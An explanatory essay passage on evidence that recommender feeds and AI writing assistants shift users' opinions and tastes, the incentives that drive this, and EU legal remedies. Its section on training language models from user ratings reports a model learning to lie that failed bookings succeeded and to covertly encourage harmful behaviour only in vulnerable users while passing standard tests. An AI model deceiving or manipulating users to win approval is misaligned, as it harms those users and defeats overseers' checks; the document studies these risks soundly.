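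People rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The day after the experiment, those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise. The first effect could be close to zero or nearly twice as large (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06 degrees). But the two experiments moved people in opposite directions by similar amounts, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

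Most participants (74%) said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. People felt angrier and sadder while reading feeds with more hostile posts, but their emotions did not differ significantly in the survey after the experiment. The changes to the feeds also did not significantly affect how often people shared or liked posts or how long they spent on X.

Piccardi and colleagues compare the shifts to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. That comparison is reasonable for the size of the effect, but the national change has lasted for years, and the researchers did not follow participants beyond the next day.

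### Switching X's own algorithm on and off

Piccardi and colleagues designed their own ranking, so their experiment doesn't show how X's ranking affects people. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test from the summer of 2023, when X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

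About three-quarters of the participants already used the algorithmic feed, so the experiment could measure the effects both of starting to use the algorithm and of stopping.

| Share of participants who | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
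| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

People who started using the algorithm became more conservative on these questions and gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime. People who stopped using it did not change significantly. That comparison involved about three times as many people as the first, so a small sample does not explain the result. Neither starting nor stopping changed which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

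Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed more posts from conservatives and political activists than the chronological feed did, and far fewer from news organisations. New users of the algorithm began to follow some of the conservative activists it showed them, and those activists would have stayed in their feeds if they had gone back to chronological order. When long-standing users switched the algorithm off, they kept following the same accounts.

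The table fits this explanation. After seven weeks, the new users of the algorithm resembled people who had used it all along, at least on these three measures. But the people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment were older and better educated on average. Adjusting for the known differences didn't change the result, though the groups may also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. The opinion shifts seem to have come mainly from Republicans and independents.

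### Why did Facebook and Instagram show so little change?

In a similar experiment during the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. Another study in the same project, on political sources that share the user's views, also found no effect on polarisation.

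The experiment on X offers a good explanation for the chronological-feed result. Guess and colleagues switched the algorithm off for people who had already been using it. When Gauthier and colleagues did the same on X, they found no significant effect on attitudes. A study that only removes an algorithm can miss effects that occurred when people first started using it.

This doesn't explain why Piccardi and colleagues could change existing users' feelings in a week. They removed nearly all of one kind of post, whereas switching to chronological order changes many things at once. Some of those changes may cancel out. In the 2023 experiment, for example, people who switched the algorithm off saw fewer posts from liberal activists but more from liberal and conservative news outlets.

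Some of the disagreement also comes from what the researchers measured. Neither Guess and colleagues nor Gauthier and colleagues found a change in hostility between parties. The shifts on X were in opinions about current events, which the University of St.Gallen suggests may change faster than political identity. The studies also covered different platforms and years, and the results on X may depend on what its owner wants the algorithm to promote.

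None of these experiments could capture what happens when everyone's feed changes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that people felt worse about their political opponents after reading tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement algorithm than after reading them in chronological order. It points out that an algorithm may also change what people post. An experiment that alters a few thousand feeds doesn't change the incentives for what to post, so it could underestimate the algorithm's total effect.

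### How long do the changes last?

The table shows what the main experiments measured and when.

| Experiment | Behaviour | Stated beliefs and feelings | When measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restaurant reviews, 2018 | More positive writing | No significant change | Right after each review |
| Photo captions, 2020 | Shorter, more predictable writing | Not measured | During the task |
| Essays on social media, 2023 | Arguments moved towards the assistant's side | Moved the same way | Right after the task |
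| Essays on policy issues, published 2026 | Arguments moved towards the assistant's side | Moved the same way | Right after the task |
| Hostile posts on X, 2024 | No significant change | Feelings towards the other party changed | During the week and the day after |
| X's algorithm, 2023 | People followed more conservative accounts after switching it on | Opinions on current issues changed after switching it on | After about seven weeks |
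| Facebook and Instagram feeds, 2020 | People used the platforms less | No detectable change | Two weeks to three months after the start |

None of these experiments tested for a lasting change in preference. In the longest ones, researchers surveyed people who were still using the feed they had been assigned. A direct test would be to take the system away, wait several months and then see what people choose.

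The closest evidence is that people on X kept following the same accounts after they switched the algorithm off, which would continue to affect what they read. But unfollowing an account takes some effort, so people may have kept these accounts out of habit rather than because they still wanted to read them.

Deeper attitudes will probably be harder to change. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a paper on predictive text and gender bias, cites evidence that people's unconscious biases may shift briefly but are difficult to change meaningfully. Weaker beliefs change more readily in response to new information. This is mildly reassuring, but years of daily use might have effects that don't appear within seven weeks.

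Mor Naaman, a researcher on both essay studies, argues in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that even a small shift could matter if millions of people use the same model. If one adult in ten wrote about a referendum with an assistant that leaned the same way for everyone, and support among those people rose by ten percentage points, as it did in the 2023 experiment, overall support would rise by one point. That could decide a close vote, unless the effect wore off before polling day or other assistants pushed equally hard the other way.

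Researchers have shown that suggestions and feeds can cause small, measurable shifts in what people write and what they say they believe, often without people noticing. The evidence is strongest for writing assistants, where two papers report the same pattern on several topics. For feeds, the results depend on the platform, what researchers change and what they ask. Researchers do not yet know whether such systems change what people want in the long run. Most of the experiments that measured beliefs were about politics and public issues, and none shows whether someone who lets an assistant pick their clothes for a year ends up with different taste.

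## Why would a system shape preferences if nobody asked it to?

An adaptive system learns from people's choices, but its own earlier selections helped produce those choices. This happens on a small scale in a menu that moves frequently used items to the top. Suppose someone can format a heading with either of two equally good commands and happens to try one first. The menu moves that command to the top, where it is quicker to reach, so the person uses it again, and the software counts each use as further evidence that the command belongs there. After a month, the usage record shows a clear preference that the person didn't have at the start.

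The menu's maker gains nothing from this loop, but the owner of a feed or a shopping assistant may gain a lot because some tastes are easier to serve than others.

### When changing someone's taste pays

Suppose a video app can recommend cookery programmes or quiz shows, and scores a point each time the viewer watches one to the end. Cookery programmes match the viewer's current taste and earn an average of 0.6 points each. The first quiz show earns an average of only 0.5, but watching it shifts the viewer's taste, and every later one earns an average of 0.9.

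Over one round, cookery earns more than quiz shows, 0.6 against 0.5. Over ten rounds, cookery earns 6.0 and quiz shows earn 0.5 + (9 × 0.9) = 8.6. The owner asked only for more finished videos, but changing the viewer's taste happens to be the best way to get them.

More generally, suppose a shift in taste costs *c* points in the first round and gains *g* points in each later one. Over *n* rounds it pays when

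*g* × (*n* − 1) > *c*.

Here *c* is 0.1 and *g* is 0.3, so a successful shift puts the app ahead from the second round. The shift doesn't have to be likely to succeed. If it happens with probability *q*, and the app goes back to cookery when it fails, the average total over ten rounds is 0.5 + 9 × (0.6 + 0.3*q*). That is more than the 6.0 from showing only cookery whenever *q* is above about 4%. An app with millions of viewers could find such a gamble by trial and error, even if nothing in its code refers to taste.

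*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why one taste might lead to more engagement than another. More content may be available to satisfy that taste, or people with a strong taste for one kind of content may engage more than people with mild tastes.

The arithmetic explains why the app would change the viewer's taste, but not whether the change is bad for them. They may enjoy quiz shows more than they ever enjoyed cookery.

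### Incentives that designers do not see

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that rewarding a system only for the next click may not prevent it from shaping users' preferences. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve by making better predictions or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. They call an incentive "hidden" when the system behaves as if the incentive were not there.

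In one of their tests, a simple learning program chose each round whether to give up half a point to make its next round worth one point more. The researchers rewarded it only for the current round, so it should never have given up the half point, and programs trained in the ordinary way almost never did.

The researchers then added a second layer of training, which ran many copies of the program side by side and periodically replaced the worst-performing fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. With this layer added, the programs often made the sacrifice, especially in large groups, even though the reward for each round had not changed. A program that had made sacrifices earlier was collecting the benefits by the time the programs were compared, so it was kept.

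Even without the second layer, one standard learning method learned the same behavior in three of five runs. A program that tends to repeat its actions will often make a new sacrifice in the same round that it benefits from the previous sacrifice, so it can wrongly attribute the high score to the new one.

Companies may add a second layer of training without thinking of it as training. If engineers try several versions of a feed, keep the one with the most engagement after a month and build the next versions from it, they favour any version that happened to change its users in ways that raised engagement. This can happen even if each version is optimised only for the next click.

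Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site on which seeing an article at the top of the page always increased a reader's interest in its topic. Readers who liked what they saw came back more often, and others gradually stopped visiting. With the second layer, the recommender became accurate sooner, but readers' interests changed faster and further. The audience usually ended up with only one type of reader. The researchers built the simulation so that recommendations would change people, so the useful finding is that a different training method made the changes larger.

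The proposed remedy was to keep moving the learning programs between separate copies of the environment, so that no program benefited from its own earlier sacrifices. This worked well in the simple tests but failed on the simulated news site.

### Estimating the shift in advance

Carroll and colleagues (2022) argue that companies should estimate how a recommender will change people before releasing it. Their method trains a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model learns how tastes develop, then simulates the same users with an untried recommender.

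The researchers tested the idea on simulated users who all began with similar tastes. Users with certain other tastes chose more consistently, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting people towards those tastes. The researchers compared a recommender that aimed for immediate engagement with one that aimed for engagement over the whole series of recommendations. They also trained versions of both with a penalty for shifting tastes. The table shows how what users consumed scored by three standards.

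| Recommender | By users' tastes at the time | By the tastes they started with | By the tastes random recommendations would have given them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender ranked highest when judged by the tastes users had acquired, but lowest when judged by the tastes they started with. An ordinary engagement report would include only the first measure and would therefore rank this recommender top.

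With the penalty, the long-term recommender's engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper calls this drop slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily. The penalised version's high scores in the other two columns are expected because the researchers trained it on all three standards.

Those scores use the simulated users' true tastes, which no company could see. When the researchers estimated the scores with their learned model instead, the penalised recommender still ranked above the unpenalised one. But their estimate of the unpenalised one's combined score was 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. A company using this method might therefore identify the worse system but underestimate how bad it was.

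The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which the system would be rewarded for influencing users, and they noted that nobody had measured how often this happens in practice. If the simulations are a good guide, a feed chosen for its results over several months will shift users' tastes more than one chosen for its results over a day. A company could test this by randomly assigning people to the two feeds, later giving everyone the same feed, and comparing what they choose. The prediction would be wrong if the two groups made similar choices.

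### Language models that learn from thumbs-up ratings

Chatbot companies can also train their models on users' ratings, and a model can earn a good rating by influencing the user instead of doing the task well. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They took a small language model that already had safety training and repeatedly updated it on conversations that the users had rated especially high or low. The conversations covered therapy-style support, travel bookings, personal advice and politics.

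Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see that. The model learned to tell users that their booking had gone through, because they gave bad ratings when it admitted the failure.

Even when only 2% of the users in the therapy-style conversations rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from what they revealed about themselves. It gave them that encouragement and gave everyone else appropriate advice. With so few such users, its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language had not changed, so a company that checked only average behaviour would probably have missed the problem.

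The remedies only partly helped. When Williams and colleagues mixed in examples of safe behaviour, the model scored better on the standard tests but behaved almost as badly with vulnerable users. When they had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings and began talking people out of travelling.

Most of this is deception to win approval, which differs from changing what somebody wants. The advice conversations come closer to the quiz-show example. Users were undecided about trying something harmful. The researchers arranged for those who tried it to have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users tried it. The researchers acknowledge that this setup was unrealistic.

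They used no real people, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges because training on longer ones was too unstable. They cite an experiment with real people by Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human approval can lead a model to mislead the people who grade it on factual and coding questions. A model has no history with such graders, whereas a chatbot with a memory may have stored a great deal about the user who rates it.

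### Whose preferences should count?

A system that aims to satisfy a person's preferences needs a rule about which ones to satisfy if they change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant can respect her earlier wish or her present one, but not both.

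Their mathematical framework extends the usual description of a learning system, in which one fixed function scores every outcome. In their version, the scoring function depends on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but he would want them if he became a believer. The system loses 100 points for showing him the first one and gains 100 for each one after that. Doing nothing scores zero, so turning Bob into a believer gives a higher total from the third step onward.

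Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the system can earn a higher average score once the person has changed than it could if they never changed, then changing the person is the best policy over a long enough period.

Making a system look only a short way ahead does not solve the problem, because it would always choose clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly because a system that looks further ahead would avoid clickbait.

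The paper compares eight rules for deciding whose preferences should count. One test case, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would dislike being one.

| Preferences that count | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Those the person has at each moment | The system gains by moving people to tastes that are easy to satisfy |
| Those they end up with | Their earlier objections count for nothing, so the system gains even more by changing them |
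| Those they start with | The system holds people to views they might have outgrown, or makes the poet miserable |
| Those they would have developed without the system | It can't help people improve on that path, and still pushes the poet into poetry |
| Those of each moment, with all influence forbidden | The system can often do little or nothing |
| Those of the moment, looking one step ahead | The system is less capable and still chooses clickbait |
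| One set that somebody judges correct | Somebody has to make that judgement |
| All of them, so that no possible self is worse off than without the system | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

Feeds that maximise engagement roughly follow the first rule. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is closer to the second, because people judge an answer after it has affected them.

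The paper leaves open the possibility that the problem may be manageable. People manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes count, and an AI system might reach similarly acceptable compromises.

### A budget for influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) think that the last rule in the table would too often recommend doing nothing. They consider influence on preferences natural and unavoidable, and propose limiting it. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) similarly accepts that personalised models could manipulate people or lock in their values, but argues that developers can manage these risks by holding every version to the same safety limits.

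Kanwal and Tran compare how a person's preferences would develop with the system and under some baseline. Let Δ*ₜ* be the distance between the two at time *t*. They set a total budget *B* and a maximum *δ*, and allow a system only if

Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ*ₜ* ≤ *B*, and no single Δ is greater than *δ*.

For example, suppose someone would spend 20% of their viewing time on politics under the baseline, and a feed raises that share by two percentage points a week. The gaps over five weeks are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 percentage points. If the maximum for any week is 7 and the budget for the sum of the gaps is 25, the feed exceeds the maximum in the fourth week and the budget in the fifth.

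The formulas need work. Kanwal and Tran mean the maximum to limit the speed of change, but it limits the size of the gap. A sudden jump of seven points would be allowed, while a slow drift would eventually exceed the maximum. To limit speed, the rule would have to compare each week's gap with the previous week's.

The budget also keeps shrinking after a person's preferences stop changing. A single lasting shift of five points would use up a budget of 25 in five weeks, and from then on the system could comply only by pushing the person back to the baseline. Because the distance is measured between average preferences, a feed that was equally likely to push somebody left or right could appear to have no influence.

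Better formulas could fix these problems, but choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran don't settle on one, suggesting minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path involves addiction or discrimination.

The 2022 simulation used random recommendations to approximate having no recommender, but these still shifted the simulated users' preferences, in the opposite direction from the engagement-driven recommenders. A random feed also reflects the catalogue, so if most of the videos are about football, most of the recommendations will be too.

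A chronological feed is not neutral either, because it depends on whom a person follows, and X's algorithm had already affected that for many users. Without an AI shopping agent, people would choose from a page that the shop had arranged in its own interest.

So there is no neutral baseline, but a limit can still be useful without one. Companies could measure each system against several baselines, such as the person's starting tastes, a chronological feed and a random one, and investigate any change that is large against all of them. They should also publish the baselines they use, since a company that can choose them privately can make almost any amount of influence look small.

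### What makes a change of taste wrong?

Parents, schools, friends and advertisers all shape what people want. Even making a choice can change a person's preferences, because people often come to value the option they chose more highly and the one they rejected less, particularly if they had no strong preference to begin with. Public health campaigns try to make people want fewer cigarettes. So a system does nothing wrong merely by changing someone's taste.

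On one view, influence is wrong when it is hidden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities to steer them towards the manipulator's ends (discussed in Brown 2026, *Recommended Selves*). They discuss a leaked Facebook document about detecting when young people feel "stressed" or "a failure", moments that advertisers could exploit.

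That definition fits deliberate targeting, but it fits the quiz-show app less clearly, because nobody intended to exploit anyone. Secrecy alone is too broad a test, since people rarely notice how they pick up an accent or a liking for their friends' music. Openness doesn't make influence harmless either, since people's opinions shifted in the essay experiments even after a warning that the assistant was biased.

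Another answer is that a change is wrong if the person would not endorse it later. Kanwal and Tran include this among their limits, and judge the whole history of a person's use of a system by the preferences the person ends up with. Later regret is good evidence that something went wrong, but later approval is much weaker evidence that nothing did. The system may have produced the approval along with the change, as with Bob the conspiracy theorist, who is glad that he learned what he thinks is the truth.

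Kanwal and Tran have a separate rule that would cover Bob's case. A system must not, on average, make people's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs affect what they want. But the rule doesn't cover changes that involve only taste.

Brown favours a test based on second-order desires, a term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt for desires about which desires to have. A person may want to watch celebrity gossip but wish they didn't. By this test, a feed that strengthens the habit works against the person, even if they click every time.

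Clicks and viewing time can't reveal such conflicts. The system records the same twelve seconds of viewing whether someone enjoyed a video, was drawn in by an eye-catching title, hated it, or stopped scrolling because their spouse was talking.

Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which people could set hard-to-override limits on their phone use. Although they weren't paid to, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them in place until the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day. Many people evidently want to use their phones less than they do.

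This test also rightly distinguishes between two viewers with identical scores. The app helped a quiz-show viewer who had hoped to discover new programmes, but hindered one who had hoped to watch less television. A company could apply the test in advance by asking people what they would like to want more or less of.

But the desires people start with should not always take priority. Brown describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending programmes and music with lesbian themes. If she had specified everything she wanted beforehand, she might never have seen them. Such recommendations can also mislead, since a person may see them only because of their neighbourhood. Brown therefore wants recommenders to show people which similarities they rely on and ask whether they want more of the same.

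Of the three tests, whether a change conflicts with a person's second-order desires is the most useful to a designer, and later regret is the best check on whether the designer judged correctly. Secrecy matters mainly because people can't apply either test to a change they haven't noticed.

### Can people resist?

Users could also protect themselves by ignoring recommendations. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) model people whose opinions depend on their original views, their friends' views and what they click on. A "reactive" user clicks less often each time their opinion has drifted too far from their original views.

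In the model, a reactive user almost certainly ends up not clicking if the recommendations would otherwise pull them past that limit. A user with no friends then returns to their original opinion, but one whose friends keep clicking does not, because the friends pass on the recommendations' influence.

For example, suppose opinions lie on a scale from −1 to 1, everybody starts at 0, and the platform always recommends content at 1. Each new opinion is 50% the person's original view, 30% their friends' average and 20% the recommendation. If everyone always clicks, they settle at about 0.29. If only one person stops clicking, the recommendation's 20% is split between their original view and their friends' average in the same 5:3 ratio, and they settle at about 0.11. Their opinion moves almost two-thirds less than it would have, but they give up all of the recommended content.

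Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much they value the content. The model also assumes that people know how far they have drifted and that their original views keep pulling them back. Most people in the writing and feed experiments noticed no influence, so they would have had no reason to stop clicking.

People can also try to retrain the system by refusing what tempts them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) assumes that a person decides deliberately whether to start watching something but impulsively how long to continue. Take someone who wants calm music while working but gets carried away by a favourite singer. If they play the singer for 20 minutes at a time and calm music for five, a platform that maximises listening time will recommend the singer unless they refuse the singer more than three quarters of the time. Each time they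 refuse, they give up some enjoyment now to get better recommendations later.

Shirali proves that this benefits only people who look far enough ahead. The algorithm steers everyone else towards its own objective. People need much less foresight if they have a small button that takes some effort to press and only signals disinterest. But the model assumes that a person's interests stay fixed throughout a session, so it can't show whether the button would protect tastes the system is already changing.

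## Do warnings, explanations and legal rights reduce the harm?

A "not interested" button protects only the people who press it. Designers have looked for easier defences, such as explaining the system's advice, making people think before they see the advice, and labelling manipulation as it happens. The European Union has also given people legal rights over their feeds and is considering more.

### Explanations make people agree more often

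*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested the expectation that people who can see an AI system's reasons will be better at rejecting its bad advice. It used three sets of problems and an AI about as accurate as the people it was helping. In earlier studies where explanations had seemed to help, the AI alone was more accurate than either the person or the pair, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their scores.

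People working with the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not improve the results further, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Someone who accepts 72 of its right answers and eight of its 20 wrong ones gets 84 questions right. If explanations lead that person to accept four more right answers and four more wrong ones, the total is still 84, but their overreliance (the share of wrong answers they accept) rises from 40% to 60%.

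Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), cited by Smith and colleagues, found that explanations can reduce overreliance when they make an answer easier to check. This fits the earlier rule about when checking is worth the time. For example, a shopping agent can help a shopper check its choice by showing the prices of the sweaters it rejected. If it instead writes a fluent paragraph about why its choice suits them, it mostly gives them a reason to agree.

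### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways to make people think when an AI helps them decide. They borrowed "cognitive forcing" from medicine, where it means interrupting a quick judgement so that the doctor has to reason about it. Their 199 participants made decisions about food. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

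These designs reduced overreliance significantly more than showing people an explanation did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company that chooses between designs by user satisfaction would therefore tend to drop the most effective ones.

The prompts mainly helped people with a high "need for cognition", a psychological measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. These people already gain the most from demanding interface features, so the prompts did less for those who may need protection most.

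Giving hints instead of answers, as the mathematics tutor did, suits a classroom, where students are meant to do the work themselves. Few people would keep using a shopping assistant that made them work out the answer.

Prompts also become harder to justify as AI systems improve. Suppose a prompt takes 15 seconds and cuts the share of wrong answers that people accept from 80% to 60%. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, 100 prompts take 25 minutes and prevent two errors, or about 12 minutes per error. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, preventing one error takes about an hour. That may be worthwhile to prevent a wrong drug dose but not a poor choice of sweater, so prompts make most sense when an error would be serious.

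### Labelling manipulation as it happens

DISARM, the interface Smith and colleagues tested in 2026, requires less effort from users. Participants sought advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards something harmful, such as a risky financial decision. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice in the middle of the screen warned them that it could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply identified the pressure in it as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlighted the manipulative phrase and showed the name of the tactic, how it might affect the reader and what hidden aim it might serve.

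An early version also listed every tactic in a panel beside the conversation. The 12 people who tried this version rarely used the panel and found it overwhelming, so the researchers replaced it with a summary that users could open when they wanted.

In the main experiment, people without DISARM's labels moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, while people with them moved 3.3 points, a difference of about 12 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 16). The labels worked much better than the general warnings given before or after writing in the essay experiments. But they were also more specific and appeared next to the words they described, and the chatbot's aims were more harmful, so timing may not explain the whole difference between the studies.

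People didn't have to argue with the chatbot to benefit from the labels. Those who saw the labels offered no resistance in about 40% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. But people who more often went along with the chatbot shifted further, perhaps because they were easier to persuade in the first place.

The method that produced these labels would not yet work in a product. The researchers made the chatbot plan its tactic before writing each reply, and DISARM displayed that plan. A company whose chatbot manipulates people is unlikely to publish the chatbot's plans. When the researchers asked a language model to identify the tactics from the text alone, its labels hardly agreed with theirs (0.01 to 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two of the researchers agreed with each other only moderately (0.35 to 0.49).

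The experiment also had no honest chatbot for comparison. People who saw the labels trusted the chatbot less on every measure, which was sensible because it was manipulating them. But we don't know whether they would have discounted good advice just as much if DISARM had wrongly labelled it.

A detector that labels manipulative replies could easily give more false warnings than correct ones. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 replies are manipulative, and the detector flags 90% of the manipulative replies and 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 18 manipulative replies and 49 honest ones, so nearly three-quarters of its warnings would be false. Users would probably learn to ignore the warnings, as people learn to ignore an inaccurate toolbar.

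Disclosure can backfire. Smith and colleagues cite research in which people who learned of an adviser's bias felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

### The right to a feed without profiling

The EU's Digital Services Act gives people some control over what platforms show them. Under Article 27, online platforms must state in their terms and conditions the main parameters they use to decide what users see. If a platform offers more than one way of ranking content, users must be able to switch between them at any time, using a control in the part of the screen where the content appears.

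Article 38 applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one option that does not use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data such as online behaviour. The right covers advertisements that a recommender system selects, according to *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025). The European Data Protection Board's guidelines add that platforms should present the options equally and stop collecting data to profile users who choose the option without profiling (EDPB, 2025).

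The European Commission, which enforces these rules on the largest platforms, does not seem to know how many people use that option. In August 2025 it invited bids for research into how often people switch, according to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026). In a survey of 6,217 people in six countries, about 20% said they would opt out of personalised recommendations, but people often don't do what they say they will. About a quarter of the participants in the 2023 experiment on X were already using the chronological feed, which suggests that a fair number of people will use a simple switch on the main screen. The participants were Americans who had agreed to join a study, so the figure may not apply to Europeans on other platforms.

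The right to a feed without profiling may come too late for many users. Switching off X's algorithm did not undo its effect on opinions, so such a feed should protect new users better than people whose choice of accounts to follow already reflects years of recommendations.

### What happened when people tried to use it

The Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in September 2025 because Facebook and Instagram made the option of a non-profiled feed hard to find and went back to the profiled feed whenever someone reopened the app or moved to another section. A person who opened Instagram ten times a day would have had to choose the non-profiled feed more than 3,600 times a year.

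On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to remember each Dutch user's choice. It said that having to choose repeatedly caused "choice fatigue". Meta had argued that the changes would take at least six to twelve months, but it released them to most Dutch users after about three. An appeal court upheld the ruling in March 2026 and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. The changes apply only in the Netherlands.

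Official audits had not helped much. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) quotes Meta's auditor, EY, which inspected Facebook and concluded that the control was "directly and easily accessible". The court found that it was not on several screens. EY may have examined a different version, but checking that a control exists is a weak test of whether people can use it.

YouTube makes the choice unattractive in another way, according to EDRi's *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complained to the Belgian regulator that people can get recommendations without profiling only by switching off their YouTube history and losing their record of what they have watched. The screens for setting up an account do not mention this option.

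The Commission's latest case would shift some responsibility from users to the platform. On 6 November 2026 it said that TikTok's "For You" feed appeared to break the law by drawing people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos, including videos about sadness and body image. Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that regulators want TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to what people explicitly say they want. TikTok already has a "not interested" button, which the Commission considers ineffective.

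This would address the problem that viewing time is a weak measure of what people want. Officials said no EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations before (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). The EU's findings against TikTok are preliminary, and the company calls them "fundamentally inaccurate".

### Does the AI Act ban unintended manipulation?

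The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Article 5 covers a system only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It causes someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
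- That decision causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, and it has the same harm threshold.

The words "aim or effect" matter for preference shaping because they cover distortion that a company did not intend. Under the Act's preamble, the company need not have intended the harm either. But a technique that is not subliminal must still be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, and it is unclear whether that includes a technique an algorithm found by trial and error.

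The ban would most plausibly apply to a chatbot like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the few users who rewarded it. The quiz-show app would almost certainly fall outside the ban, since it deceives nobody and a new taste for quiz shows does no significant harm. An essay assistant secretly instructed to favour one side is purposeful enough for the ban, but a small change in someone's opinion of standardised testing would be hard to call significant harm. The ban therefore covers some of the worst cases but leaves out most of the gradual shifts that researchers have measured.

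The third condition would also be difficult to prove, because someone would have to show what the person would have decided without the system, which is the baseline problem again.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed a broader consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. The European Parliament and the Council of member states still have to agree on it before it can become law. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would prohibit any trader from running an online interface in ways likely to manipulate consumers or materially distort their economic behaviour. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for large cross-border infringements.

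Article 10 does not require significant harm, so it could cover cases that the AI Act leaves out. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that, under the proposal, continuing to use a service would also count as a commercial decision. An app that manipulated people into watching for longer could therefore break the rule even if they bought nothing. It is less clear whether a recommender's choice of videos counts as part of the interface.

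Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and some AI interactions. It mostly requires companies to let users turn them off. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), a critique by an EDRi policy adviser, reports that the Commission considered requiring companies to turn these features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because of concerns about disrupting business models and the consumer experience.

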